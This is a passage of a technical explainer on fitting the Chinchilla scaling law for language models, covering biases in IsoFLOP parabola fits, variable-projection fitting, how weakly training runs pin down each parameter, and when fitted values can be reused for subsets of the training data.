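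It is also biased when α and β differ, because an IsoFLOP curve is not a parabola. Let x = ln(N/N_opt), so that x is 0 at the true optimum. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the loss formula and expanding around the optimum gives

L ≈ L_min + K[x² + (β − α)x³/3]

where K is positive and depends on the budget. The cubic term makes one side of the valley steeper than the other, and it vanishes only if α = β. When α is larger, the loss rises faster for models that are too small than for models that are too large. A parabola is symmetric, so the best-fitting one has its lowest point too far towards the large models.

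If a team trains 15 models at each budget, spaced evenly in log N from 1/m to m times the true optimum, the expansion gives a shift of about 0.11(α − β)(ln m)² in the lowest point of the fitted parabola. For α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and m = 16, the estimated optimal model size is about 5% too large. Because the compute budget is fixed, the estimated token count is about 5% too small.

Czech and colleagues found the same in simulated runs with no noise and perfectly centred model sizes. With those exponents, the method recommended 0.3% too few tokens when m was 2 and 5.1% too few when m was 16. With α three times as large as β, the errors were 1.7% and 23%. More runs of the same design would not reduce these errors, since the runs had no noise to average out. The percentage error is the same at every compute budget, so the method gets the exponent of compute right but the constant multiplier wrong.

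A narrow range of model sizes reduces this bias but worsens another. Researchers have to guess where the optimum is before training, and if the guess is off, the parabola's lowest point shifts even when α = β. The shift is larger for narrow ranges because they contain fewer models near the true optimum. If the guess gets worse as the budgets grow, the exponent is also wrong, and the error increases with extrapolation.

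Czech and colleagues estimated the cost in practice by recovering the IsoFLOP points from a figure in Meta's Llama 3 paper and using them to plan a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute of the largest Llama 3 model. Parabolas fitted to the points gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the loss formula did. According to the direct fit, a better split between model size and tokens would have reached the same loss with 6.5% less compute, saving about $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million). The wasted compute is small compared with the error in tokens because loss changes little near the optimum.

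The 6.5% figure assumes the direct fit is correct, since nobody trained both models to compare them. Unequal exponents also explain little of it. For Llama 3, α and β are nearly equal, and in a simulation with those exponents only 0.2% of the compute was wasted, even when model sizes drifted off centre. The two methods agreed almost exactly once Czech and colleagues removed badly centred points and budgets at which the curve was too flat to locate a minimum. Unequal exponents could waste more compute with other kinds of data. In the same simulation, the waste was 8.0% for a model of audio and text and 10.1% for one that combined several kinds of data.

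Even under ideal conditions, with equal exponents and centred model sizes, the parabola fits gave estimates of the compute exponent with about eight times the variance of those from a direct fit to the same simulated runs.

### Solving for E, A and B directly

The direct fit is hard for an optimizer because the objective is very steep in some directions and almost flat in others. In an example with α three times as large as β, Czech and colleagues found that the squared error curved 3.5 × 10¹¹ times as sharply in the steepest direction as in the flattest. Moving in the two flattest directions changed almost only A and B, so an optimizer can meet its stopping rule before they have converged.

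Their solution, variable projection, works because the formula is linear in E, A and B once α and β are fixed. It has four steps.

1. Choose a pair of exponents and compute N_i^−α and D_i^−β for every run.
2. Find the E, A and B that minimise the sum of (L_i − E − A·N_i^−α − B·D_i^−β)². This is a linear regression with an exact solution, and a non-negative version of it prevents negative coefficients.
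3. Repeat for a grid of exponent pairs, such as 32 values of α by 32 values of β, and keep the pair with the smallest error.
4. Refine α and β with a local optimizer, solving again for E, A and B at each step.

The search now covers two numbers instead of five, and in the same example the ratio of the steepest to the flattest curvature falls to about 11. The grid of starting points can also be much finer, because 1,024 points allow 32 values for each of two exponents but only four for each of five parameters.

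Czech and colleagues compared the methods by fitting 9,216 sets of simulated runs with each one. The runs had noise, badly centred model sizes and α three times as large as β. The worst error in β/(α+β) was 34% with variable projection and 44% with the 2022 objective and a grid of starting points. It was 296% when the optimizer started from a single random point, and 716% with parabolas. Variable projection and the 2022 procedure were about equally accurate in typical cases, so the advantage of variable projection is that it avoids rare large errors, which matter because a team usually runs such a study only once.

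The linear step uses a less robust objective, squared error on the raw loss, which a few bad runs can distort, so Czech and colleagues usually removed outliers from real data first. The fitted values also depend on the objective. On 217 of the reconstructed DeepMind runs, they obtained β = 0.459 with squared error on the raw loss, 0.443 with squared error on the log-loss, and 0.408 with a Huber objective. Squared error on the raw loss suits noise of the same size in every run, and they found no strong evidence in six real collections that the noise varied with the compute budget.

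Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, propose a branch-and-bound method that can prove a fit is the best possible, which even a fine grid search can't do. The method divides the parameter space into boxes, calculates the lowest fitting loss that each box could contain, and discards those that can't beat the best fit so far. On four published collections of runs, they found that a standard fit from 3,125 starting points ended between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible fitting loss. Their version of the standard fit averages the Huber losses and keeps the software's default stopping settings, so some of this gap may come from the optimizer stopping too early, as it did in the 2022 fit.

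A full grid of starting points is impractical for extended versions of the law, such as those with extra parameters for each source of text. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) instead uses basin-hopping, which alternates random jumps with L-BFGS. In an example with three sources, basin-hopping needed far fewer L-BFGS runs than random restarts did to reach a low fitting loss.

### A procedure for fitting the law today

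Someone fitting the five numbers now can combine the robust objective of 2022 with the more reliable search.

1. Vary N and D independently, with a wide spread of tokens per parameter. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), two designs of runs on Wikipedia text gave values of A as far apart as 4.26 million and 239.
2. End each learning-rate schedule with its run, and measure every final loss on the same held-out text. Count parameters the same way throughout, since Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer found that leaving out the embedding parameters, which represent the tokens, can change the fit substantially.
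3. Fit the runs by variable projection and plot the residuals. If any runs look faulty, report the fit with and without them.
4. Starting from that solution and from a grid of others, minimise the sum of the Huber losses on log-loss. Tighten the stopping thresholds until the five numbers no longer change.
5. Refit without the largest runs and check how well the result predicts them.
6. Resample the runs with replacement at least 1,000 times, and let the optimizer converge each time.
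7. Publish the exponents to at least four decimal places, together with the table of runs and the code.

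## How tightly do the training runs determine each number?

Even a perfect optimizer would leave the five numbers uncertain, because quite different values can give almost the same losses over the range of the runs. For example, raising α by 0.05 and multiplying A by 2.8 leaves the finite-size term almost unchanged at one billion parameters, since (10⁹)^0.05 ≈ 2.8. At other sizes the term changes by a factor of about (N/10⁹)^−0.05, which makes it about 12% larger at 10⁸ parameters and 11% smaller at 10¹⁰.

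With the refitted values from Besiroglu and colleagues, 12% of the term at 10⁸ parameters is still 0.10 nats, which is large enough for a careful study to detect. But a change in E can offset most of what remains. The table compares the refitted values with an alternative set, chosen to match them between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ parameters. B and β are the same in both.

| | Refitted values | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
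| E | 1.8172 | 1.8657 |
| A | 482 | 1,147 |
| α | 0.3478 | 0.3978 |
| E + A/N^α at 10⁸ parameters | 2.613 | 2.619 |
| at 10⁹ | 2.174 | 2.167 |
| at 10¹⁰ | 1.978 | 1.986 |
| at 10¹² | 1.850 | 1.885 |

Between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ parameters, the two curves differ by at most 0.009 nats, which is less than the precision of the losses recovered from DeepMind's figure. At 10¹² parameters, they differ by 0.035 nats, about twice as much as doubling Chinchilla's parameters would lower its loss.

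### Why predicted losses can be reliable when the parameters are not

Each run measures the sum of the three terms and never one term alone, so the runs determine some combinations of the numbers much better than the numbers themselves. The logarithm of the finite-size term is ln A − α ln N, and its variance is

Var(ln A) + (ln N)²·Var(α) − 2 ln N·Cov(ln A, α)

The estimates of α and A have a large positive covariance, because a fit with a higher α needs a higher A. In the refit, α has a standard error of about 0.02, which alone would make the finite-size term uncertain by about 40% at a billion parameters. Most of this uncertainty cancels against the error in A, but readers can't see that from a table that lists only the two standard errors without the covariance.

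The cancellation works only near the middle of the fitted range. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty in an exponent makes a forecast more uncertain with the logarithm of its distance from the training runs. An error of 0.02 in α adds about 9% to the uncertainty of the finite-size term at 100 times the central model size. Uncertainty in E adds to this, and it is hard to reduce because changes in the other parameters can offset a change in E, as Videau and colleagues note.

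*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which fits a longer formula with an added overfitting term, describes which runs would determine each number. Large models trained on a lot of data determine E. A range of model sizes, all with plenty of data, determines A and α, and a range of training lengths for large models determines B and β. These are the most expensive runs, so a typical study has few of them. On DeepMind's runs, the longer formula splits the effect of data into two power laws, with exponents of 0.18 and 1.30, whereas the Chinchilla refit has a single exponent of 0.37.

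A researcher who only wants to predict losses within the range of the training runs may not need the five fitted parameters. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), a small neural network and a kernel regression (a flexible method of smoothing between data points) each predicted the losses of held-out DeepMind runs with almost half the mean squared error of the Chinchilla formula. But neither method gives an exponent that can be reused for another dataset.

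### Equally good fits, different forecasts

Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much the predictions of equally good fits can differ. They used 123 of DeepMind's runs, 133 of Meta's Llama 3 runs, 149 runs on DCLM, an open web dataset, and 81 runs from Delphi, an open suite of models. For each collection, they searched for other sets of five numbers whose fitting loss on the same runs was no higher than the standard fit's. They kept the two sets that gave the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest training compute, with 20 tokens per parameter.

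The two extreme fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best collection and 146 in the worst. Mlodozeniec and Frei call this a Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for very different models fitting the same data about equally well.

These factors correspond to small differences in loss. With the refitted values, multiplying Chinchilla's compute by 14 at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters lowers the predicted loss by about 0.06 nats, and multiplying it by 146 lowers it by about 0.09. The loss curve is so flat at this scale that a 3% disagreement about loss becomes a very large disagreement about compute. This matters less to a developer predicting the loss of a planned run than to one estimating the compute needed to reach a target loss.

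Some of the spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard fits had not reached the lowest possible fitting loss. To isolate the rest, Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten synthetic data points from two power laws joined in the middle, added 2% noise, and fitted a simpler law, L = E + A/C^α. Two fits whose fitting losses differed by less than 0.12% gave estimates of the required compute that differed by a factor of 74.6 at 300 times the fitted range. They proved that the better fit was within 0.02% of the best possible, so a better optimiser wouldn't help. Because they designed the example to be ambiguous, it shows that the spread can persist under perfect optimisation but not how often this happens.

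The ranges are also not confidence intervals, because Mlodozeniec and Frei took the measured losses as given and did not consider how they would change if the runs were repeated. Their search on the real collections may also have missed more extreme fits. A wide range does not mean that the usual fit is wrong. Delphi's developers checked their extrapolations by training seven larger models, with up to about 300 times the compute of the fitted runs. Researchers need runs like these because they can't tell from the fitting loss which of the near-equal fits will forecast best.

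### Why one ratio of tokens to parameters is not enough

Some collections of runs are much more ambiguous than others, and the ratio of tokens to parameters is a large part of the reason. Many developers train every model in a study at the same ratio, often 20. If D = kN in every run, the formula becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

Both terms now depend on N alone. If α and β are equal, they merge into a single term, (A + B/k^α)/N^α. The runs can then determine the sum in brackets, but any split of it between A and B fits equally well. If α and β are only close, as they usually are, the runs can in principle determine the split, but the estimate is very sensitive to noise. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* calculated this sensitivity for 14 model sizes and the 2022 exponents, which differ by 0.06. The confidence interval for A was roughly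 10,000 times as wide as the interval for the combined coefficient.

They also tested two designs by training about 1,900 small models, from 5 million to 77 million parameters, on five text collections. One design used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other used every combination of 10 model sizes and 12 dataset sizes, so the ratio varied much more. They fitted four scaling laws to each design's runs and used each fit to predict the same held-out runs. R² is the share of the variation in loss that a fit accounts for.

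| Design | R² on fitted runs | R² on held-out runs | RMSE on held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ratios from 1 to 5 | 0.985 | 0.837 | 0.237 |
| Full grid | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.156 |

The narrow design fit its own runs better, but the grid had lower error on held-out runs in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. These comparisons reuse the same trained models with different starting points for the fit, so they are far from 1,500 independent experiments.

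The grid's advantage was much less clear at ratios of 10 to 15, which are closer to what developers use. It did better in only 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. When Kricheli and colleagues drew equal-sized subsets from ten public collections of runs, the grid-like subsets did better about half the time. The algebra for a single ratio holds at any scale, but a few well-separated ratios may be nearly as good as a grid. Kricheli and colleagues suggest two, such as 20 and 400, with half the runs at each. DeepMind's ratios ran from 0.04 to 341 and pass their test for sufficient spread, but 13 of the 24 published designs they checked fail it.

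A grid doesn't guarantee good parameters either. On Wikipedia text, the best model size grows as C^0.36 according to the fit from the narrow design, and as C^0.68 according to the fit from the grid. But the grid fit also put E at zero, the lowest value allowed, and E can't be zero for real text.

The range of tokens-per-parameter ratios in the training runs can shift the estimated best ratio as well as make it less certain. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer refitted the law to several collections of runs, first using only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and then only runs with at least 22. For budgets above 10²² FLOP, the first set of fits put the best ratio below 18 and the second put it above 22.

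Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, found a similar problem with very long training. They trained 47 models, from 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. They fitted the Chinchilla formula first to the shorter runs and then to all of them. The table uses their fitted values to predict the loss of a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. The last column gives the predicted drop in loss for a 150-million-parameter model when its training data grows from 100 to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

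| Runs in the fit | E | Finite-size term | Finite-data term | Predicted loss | Gain from longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.17 | 1.37 | 1.19 | 2.73 | 0.56 |
| All runs | 1.45 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 2.73 | 0.34 |

The two fits divide the loss very differently but give about the same total for an ordinary run, though the match to two decimals is partly luck because the published exponents are rounded. They disagree for very long training, where the fit to ordinary ratios overestimates how much extra text reduces the loss. Ambiguity in how to divide the loss explains only part of this disagreement. None of the fits described the longest runs of the smallest model well, which suggests that the formula itself is too rigid for such a wide range of ratios.

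### What happens if the parameters are miscounted

The fit also depends on how researchers count N. The three possible readings of DeepMind's published model sizes gave nearly the same five numbers, so Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the sizes in four ways and refit the formula each time.

Multiplying every model's parameter count by the same factor c does little harm. It changes A to A·c^α but doesn't change the other fitted numbers, so doubling every count raises A by 27%. The best number of tokens per parameter changes, but it stays as steady as before when compute grows. Random errors in the parameter counts mainly made all the estimates less certain.

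Adding a constant is more damaging, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones. Adding c to every count changes the apparent exponent at size N to α(1 + c/N). Adding 40 million nearly doubles the exponent for DeepMind's smallest model, which has 42 million parameters, but barely changes it for a model with 10 billion. The fit uses one exponent for all sizes. As Schaeffer and colleagues varied the constant from −40 million to +40 million, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48 and E from 1.57 to 1.90, while B and β showed no trend. The fourth distortion stretched or compressed the range of sizes on a logarithmic scale, and α changed in inverse proportion to the stretch.

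Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the advice about tokens per parameter holds up under sizeable errors in the parameter counts. That is reasonable for the errors likely in DeepMind's own table, but less reassuring for anyone who wants to reuse α. Leaving out the embedding parameters has much the same effect as subtracting a constant from every model's parameter count. By Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, embeddings make up about 16 million of the 42 million parameters in DeepMind's smallest model and about 1% of those in the largest. The embedding count depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary, so two datasets with different tokenizers could appear to have different values of α for this reason alone.

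### The same text with a different training recipe

The training recipe can change the exponents substantially even when the text stays the same. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues investigated why Kaplan and colleagues had recommended much larger models than DeepMind did. They trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters on two web datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. They started from a close copy of Kaplan's 2020 setup, changed one part at a time, and estimated a, the exponent in N_opt ∝ C^a. The last column extrapolates the RefinedWeb results to Chinchilla's compute.

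| Setup | a, RefinedWeb | a, OpenWebText2 | Best model size at Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 setup | 0.835 | 0.864 | 3 trillion |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 787 billion |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 183 billion |
| Tuned optimizer settings, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 77 billion |

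The first correction only changed how compute was counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the layer that turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. That omission understates compute by about 10% for the largest models and about 90% for the smallest.

The second concerned warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its full value. The 2020 recipe used about 1.6 billion tokens for warmup at every model size. Small models had to train longer than would otherwise have been best just to finish warmup, which made small compute budgets appear to need extra data and exaggerated how fast model size should grow with the budget.

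Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run changed *a* by only 0.03, although DeepMind had favoured this explanation. The last step was to remove the decay again and choose the learning rate, the batch size and one other optimizer setting for each model size. The old batches were so large that small models were updated only a few hundred times. With the new settings, the result agreed closely with DeepMind's.

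The value of a fell by about 0.34 from the first row to the last on both datasets, although the text in each column was the same. Within a row, the values for the two datasets never differ by more than 0.03. Both datasets are English web text, so we can learn little about code or books from these results, but they show how easily a difference in recipe could be mistaken for a difference in data. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had reported a = 0.578 for OpenWebText2, higher than for its main dataset, and attributed this to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of it.

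Their models are small, and they expect all these effects to fade with scale. But many scaling studies use models just as small because large ones cost too much.

### How to compare fits from two datasets

Comparing two datasets requires training runs with the same model sizes and token counts, the same tokenizer and held-out text, and the same rules for tuning and fitting. If the two fits come from published studies that differ in any of these respects, a gap between their exponents is weak evidence about the data.

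Uncertainty is best estimated for all five numbers together, by resampling the matched pairs of runs, refitting both datasets each time, and saving each complete set of five. Separate error bars for A and α lose the covariance. It also helps to write the finite-size term as A₀·(N/N₀)^−α, where N₀ is a model size near the middle of the runs. A₀ is then the size of the term at N₀, and its error is much less correlated with the error in α. In the example that opened this section, A differs by a factor of 2.4 between the two sets of numbers, but A₀ at one billion parameters is 0.36 in one and 0.30 in the other. The finite-data term can be written in the same way.

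A comparison of two datasets' fits should start with their predicted losses rather than their parameters. Each resample gives a difference between the two predicted losses at the N and D of interest, and the spread of these differences shows whether the predictions agree. The comparison should cover both the range of the runs and the scale of the planned model. If the predictions agree in both places, a difference between the two values of A has no practical importance. If they agree only inside the range, larger runs are needed to determine whether the datasets differ at the planned scale.

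To test whether a parameter differs between two datasets, one can fit both datasets together, first with that parameter shared and then with it free. The parameter counts as different only if sharing it clearly worsens predictions for held-out runs. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) used a similar approach to compare optimizers, after separate Chinchilla fits for each one gave unreliable numbers. Its joint law uses the same five parameters for every optimizer and gives each optimizer two multipliers, one on model size and one on data. Its estimates were substantially more stable.

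## What must be true before the numbers can be reused for a subset of the data?

Suppose a team has fitted the law to training runs on a large text collection and wants to forecast the loss of a model trained on only part of it. The simplest forecast keeps the fitted values of E, A, α, B and β and changes only D. This forecast depends on seven conditions, and the formula doesn't show whether a subset meets them.

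### Seven conditions for reuse

The subset must have the same data distribution as the whole. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) describes a case where it doesn't. The paper compares open models trained on different versions of Dolma 1.7, a public text collection, using results on HumanEval, a programming test. The data exponent was 0.45 for the full mixture and 0.18 for the version without code. With these exponents, ten times as much text cuts the finite-data term by 65% for the full mixture but by only 34% for the version without code. The exponents aren't directly comparable with β for loss in nats, because Hamidieh and colleagues converted benchmark results to a common scale before fitting.

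Each training token must be new to the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke this condition by training models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web pages drawn with replacement from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small models did almost as well as with fresh text, but the gap grew quickly with scale, so a fit to the small models would have predicted too low a loss for the large ones. The larger models also trained on more tokens, and the largest saw each page about ten times as often as the smallest, so the result doesn't show that the same amount of repetition harms large models more. Hoffmann and colleagues report that even Chinchilla's training run made 1.24 passes over their main collection of web pages and 3.40 over Wikipedia.

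The loss must be measured on the same evaluation text as in the original fit. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to the training loss, which is a fair estimate of the loss on fresh text from the same mixture as long as no text repeats. A team that trains only on code and records the training loss has therefore changed the evaluation text as well as the training data.

The choice of evaluation text matters even when the training text stays the same. For *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models on three public datasets, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. On one dataset, the loss over this range fell from 3.16 to 1.61 bits per byte on humanities questions and from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and engineering questions, so the gap shrank from 0.71 to 0.05. In a test of regional varieties of English, however, Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further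 behind American English as compute grew. The fitted curves have no irreducible-loss term, so some of these differences in slope may really be differences in E.

The tokenizer must also be the same, because the law measures loss per token. Suppose a new tokenizer splits the same text into r times as many tokens and the model predicts the text as a whole equally well. The loss per token is then divided by r and the token count is multiplied by r, which gives

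E′ = E/r, A′ = A/r and B′ = B·r^(β−1)

with the same exponents. If r is 1.1, the predicted loss for Chinchilla falls from 1.97 to 1.79 nats although the model is no better. Measuring loss per byte removes this effect.

The subset runs must use the same training recipe as the runs used for the fit, including a learning-rate schedule that ends when training ends. A checkpoint from halfway through a run on the whole dataset can't replace a run on a random half, because its learning rate is still high. Hoffmann and colleagues found that results became noticeably worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run, and the checkpoint's schedule is twice as long as its training. Other recipe changes can alter the exponents, as they did in Porian and colleagues' experiments.

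The model size N and token count D must lie within the range of the fitted runs. Developers usually worry about the upper end, where Hoffmann and colleagues found that small, medium and large compute budgets gave different trends for the best model size. A subset can also fall below the lower end, which was 5 billion tokens in their runs. For 1 million tokens, Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted values give a finite-data term of 13.3 nats, which is more than the total loss of 10.4 nats for a model that gives equal probability to each of 32,000 possible tokens.

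Finally, D must count the right tokens. Code made up 4% of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 56 billion, and a forecast of the loss on code could use either number as D. With the refitted values, the finite-data term is 0.075 nats for 1.4 trillion tokens and 0.244 for 56 billion. The larger count is right if a page of news improves the model's predictions of code as much as a page of code does, and the smaller is right if it doesn't improve them at all.

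### A random subset

If a team keeps a random fraction f of the tokens and trains a model of the same size on them once, D becomes fD. The other two terms cancel, so the loss rises by

B/(fD)^β − B/D^β = (B/D^β)(f^(−β) − 1)

For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, B/D^β is 0.0752 and β is 0.3658.

| Share kept | Tokens | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 700 billion | 0.022 |
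| 1/4 | 350 billion | 0.050 |
| 1/10 | 140 billion | 0.099 |
| 1/100 | 14 billion | 0.330 |

To make up for losing half the data, the model would need about 2.4 times as many parameters, and training would take about 22% more compute than the original run. If the team keeps less than about 13% of the data, no model is large enough to compensate, because removing the data increases the loss by more than the entire finite-size term.

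The estimate of 0.022 nats is only as accurate as the values of B and β. With the values printed in 2022, halving the data would add 0.035 nats to the loss. The formula also gives the same increase for every model size, whereas several studies have found that data matters more to large models.

The formula gives an average over possible random subsets. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, treat the law as giving the expected loss when a dataset of a given size is drawn at random. A single subset could do better or worse, but probably not by much if it is large. Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026), in *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, trained an image classifier on ten random subsets of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, at each of several sizes, and found that subsets of the same size gave almost the same accuracy.

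The subset has to be drawn at random from the whole collection. The first tenth of the files might come from a few websites or a single month, which would make it a selected subset. The subset should also consist of whole documents, since isolated tokens have no context for the model to learn from.

Even a properly random subset may contain proportionally fewer near-duplicates than the very large collection it came from. Kazdan and colleagues measured how closely each document in samples from a deduplicated web collection resembled its nearest neighbour. In samples of up to about a million documents, the similarity grew steadily with sample size, as a power law would predict. Above 10 million documents, it grew much faster. If near-duplicates teach a model little, discarding half of a huge collection raises the loss by less than the formula predicts. Kazdan and colleagues could not test this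 directly, because their models were too small to treat differently worded versions of the same content as duplicates.

### A selected subset

A team can train on the whole collection and measure the loss on a selected subset, or it can train on that subset alone. The algebra is simpler in the first case, because only the measurement changes.

Loss is an average over tokens, so the loss on a mixed evaluation set is the weighted average of the losses on its parts:

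L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …

where wᵢ is the share of evaluation tokens in part i. Suppose that each part obeys the Chinchilla law with its own five numbers, and that D is the total number of training tokens, mixed in fixed proportions. If all the parts have the same α and β, the powers of N and D factor out:

L = Σwᵢ·Eᵢ + (Σwᵢ·Aᵢ)/N^α + (Σwᵢ·Bᵢ)/D^β

The whole then follows the law exactly, and its E, A and B are weighted averages of the parts' values. We can't recover the parts' values from those averages, though. If the whole has two equal parts and an E of 1.8, both parts could have an E of 1.8, or one could have 1.2 and the other 2.4.

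If the exponents differ, the whole no longer follows the law exactly. Let T be the finite-data term of the whole and sᵢ the share of T that comes from part i. The apparent exponent, meaning the slope of T on logarithmic axes with its sign reversed, is

β_app = Σsᵢ·βᵢ

As D grows, the parts with large exponents shrink fastest, so the parts with small exponents make up more of what remains. The apparent exponent therefore drifts towards the smallest exponent in the mixture. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a study of how failures of AI models grow with scale, proves a general result about sums of power laws. Applied to loss, it gives

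dβ_app/d(ln D) = −Σsᵢ(βᵢ − β_app)²

The right-hand side is minus the variance of the exponents, so the drift is fast when the exponents are far apart and zero only when they are equal. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* also proves that a straight line fitted to such a sum on logarithmic axes underestimates the sum everywhere beyond the fitted range.

If two equal parts have exponents of 0.25 and 0.45, and each has a finite-data term of 0.10 nats at 10¹¹ tokens, the apparent exponent of the whole at that point is 0.35. The table compares the true terms with an extrapolation that holds the exponent at 0.35.

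| Tokens | Part with β = 0.25 | Part with β = 0.45 | True average | Extrapolated at 0.35 | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | 0.350 |
| 10¹² | 0.0562 | 0.0355 | 0.0459 | 0.0447 | 0.327 |
| 10¹³ | 0.0316 | 0.0126 | 0.0221 | 0.0200 | 0.307 |

After a hundredfold extrapolation, the forecast is 0.0021 nats too low for the whole, 0.0117 too low for the slower part, and 0.0074 too high for the faster part. The errors on the parts mostly cancel in the average. The slower part would need about six times as many tokens to reach the forecast of 0.0200.

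An accurate forecast for a mixture is therefore weak evidence that the same numbers will work for one of its parts. The curvature is also hard to see, because at 10¹² tokens the true average differs from the extrapolation by 0.0012 nats, much less than the precision of the losses recovered from DeepMind's figure. Fitting five numbers might hide it further, because a higher E could account for the flattening.

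Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of kernel regression, a method that predicts from similar examples. In their theorem, the slowest-improving part of a mixture sets the exponent of the whole. This is only minor support, since kernel regression is much simpler than training a transformer. The paper is also inconsistent, because a larger value of one index means slower decay in its stated assumption about the data but faster decay in its theorems.

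### Separating a group's own data from the total

Training on one part alone removes text that might have helped with that part. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a law that accounts for this. They were studying how the make-up of a dataset affects accuracy for different groups, such as age groups in medical images. For group g, the law is

L_g ≈ δ_g + σ_g²/n_g^p + τ_g²/n^q

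where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total from all groups. The constant δ_g is the group's irreducible loss. The coefficient σ_g² sets the size of the term that only the group's own data can reduce, and τ_g² does the same for the term that data from any group can reduce. In the basic version, all groups have the same exponents, p and q.

A simple regression shows where the two terms come from. Suppose two groups have different baselines but respond to the other variables in the same way. Only a group's own examples help estimate its baseline, so that estimate adds an error proportional to 1/n_g. Examples from both groups help estimate the shared response, so that estimate adds an error that shrinks as 1/n. τ_g is zero if a team trains a separate model for each group, and σ_g is zero if group membership makes no difference to the predictions.

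The law predicts different losses for a group depending on which data is discarded. Suppose the group makes up a quarter of the dataset, each of its two reducible terms is 0.05 nats, and both exponents are 0.3658. Keeping only that group leaves n_g unchanged and cuts n to a quarter, which adds 0.033 nats to the group's loss. Keeping a random quarter of the whole dataset cuts both counts to a quarter and adds 0.066 nats. The Chinchilla formula predicts the same loss in both cases because its only data variable is the total size, D.

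A selected subset can also work better for the whole population than a random subset of the same size. Rolf and colleagues show that, when groups differ only in size, the best training set overrepresents small groups. If p is 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should make up about 19% of the training set.

One study fitted the law to five datasets of images, book reviews, course records and census data. The fits improved when each group had its own exponents. In the census data, for example, the exponent p was 0.018 for women and 0.21 for men. This is only weak evidence against shared exponents, because quite different parameters could fit the same results. In a separate test, the study fitted the law to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews and used it to choose the best mix of two genres for a training set of 40,000. Over ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre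 ranged from almost zero to 82%.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, later found the same instability and fitted straight lines instead. They fine-tuned classifiers on datasets of fixed size, varying each group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its training data included none of them. Alloula and colleagues suggest that a group's share matters most when the pretrained model already represents the groups very differently. In terms of the law, σ_g would be close to zero for the older patients and larger for that source of skin images.

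Language models also provide some evidence. Held and colleagues compared ten regional varieties of English and found that loss improved faster with compute for varieties from countries with more English-speaking internet users. The correlation was between 0.82 and 0.84 on the three training sets. The number of internet users is only a stand-in for the amount of training text, which they did not measure.

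### Are all tokens worth the same?

The Chinchilla formula includes the training data only as a count, so, as Bilmes and colleagues point out, it gives every dataset of the same size the same value regardless of content. To test how much content matters, they built good and bad subsets of ImageNet. Their best measure of quality was how closely a subset's images, taken together, resemble those in the full set. Each run processed 4 million images in total. Some subsets with 5% of the images gave higher accuracy than others with 20%, even when every subset had equal numbers of images of each type of object.

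The size of this effect may not carry over to language models. Bilmes and colleagues chose the worst subsets to be bad, whereas real filters are meant to select good data. The classifier also trained for about 67 passes over the 5% subsets and about 17 over the 20% subsets, but the Chinchilla law is for a single pass.

Composition also matters in text. Hamidieh and colleagues analysed 52 open language models and found that the plain law accounted for 41% of the variation in results on HumanEval. A version that included the shares of code, mathematics, books and other kinds of text accounted for 92%. The models differ in more than their data, so the comparison doesn't prove that composition is the cause.

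Differences in the value of text don't prevent reuse of the fitted parameters for a random subset, because the subset contains valuable and worthless text in about the same proportions as the whole. Selection changes those proportions. Multiplying the token count D by a constant would correct for this if good tokens were worth a fixed multiple of ordinary ones, but the value of an example can also depend on how much data the model already has.

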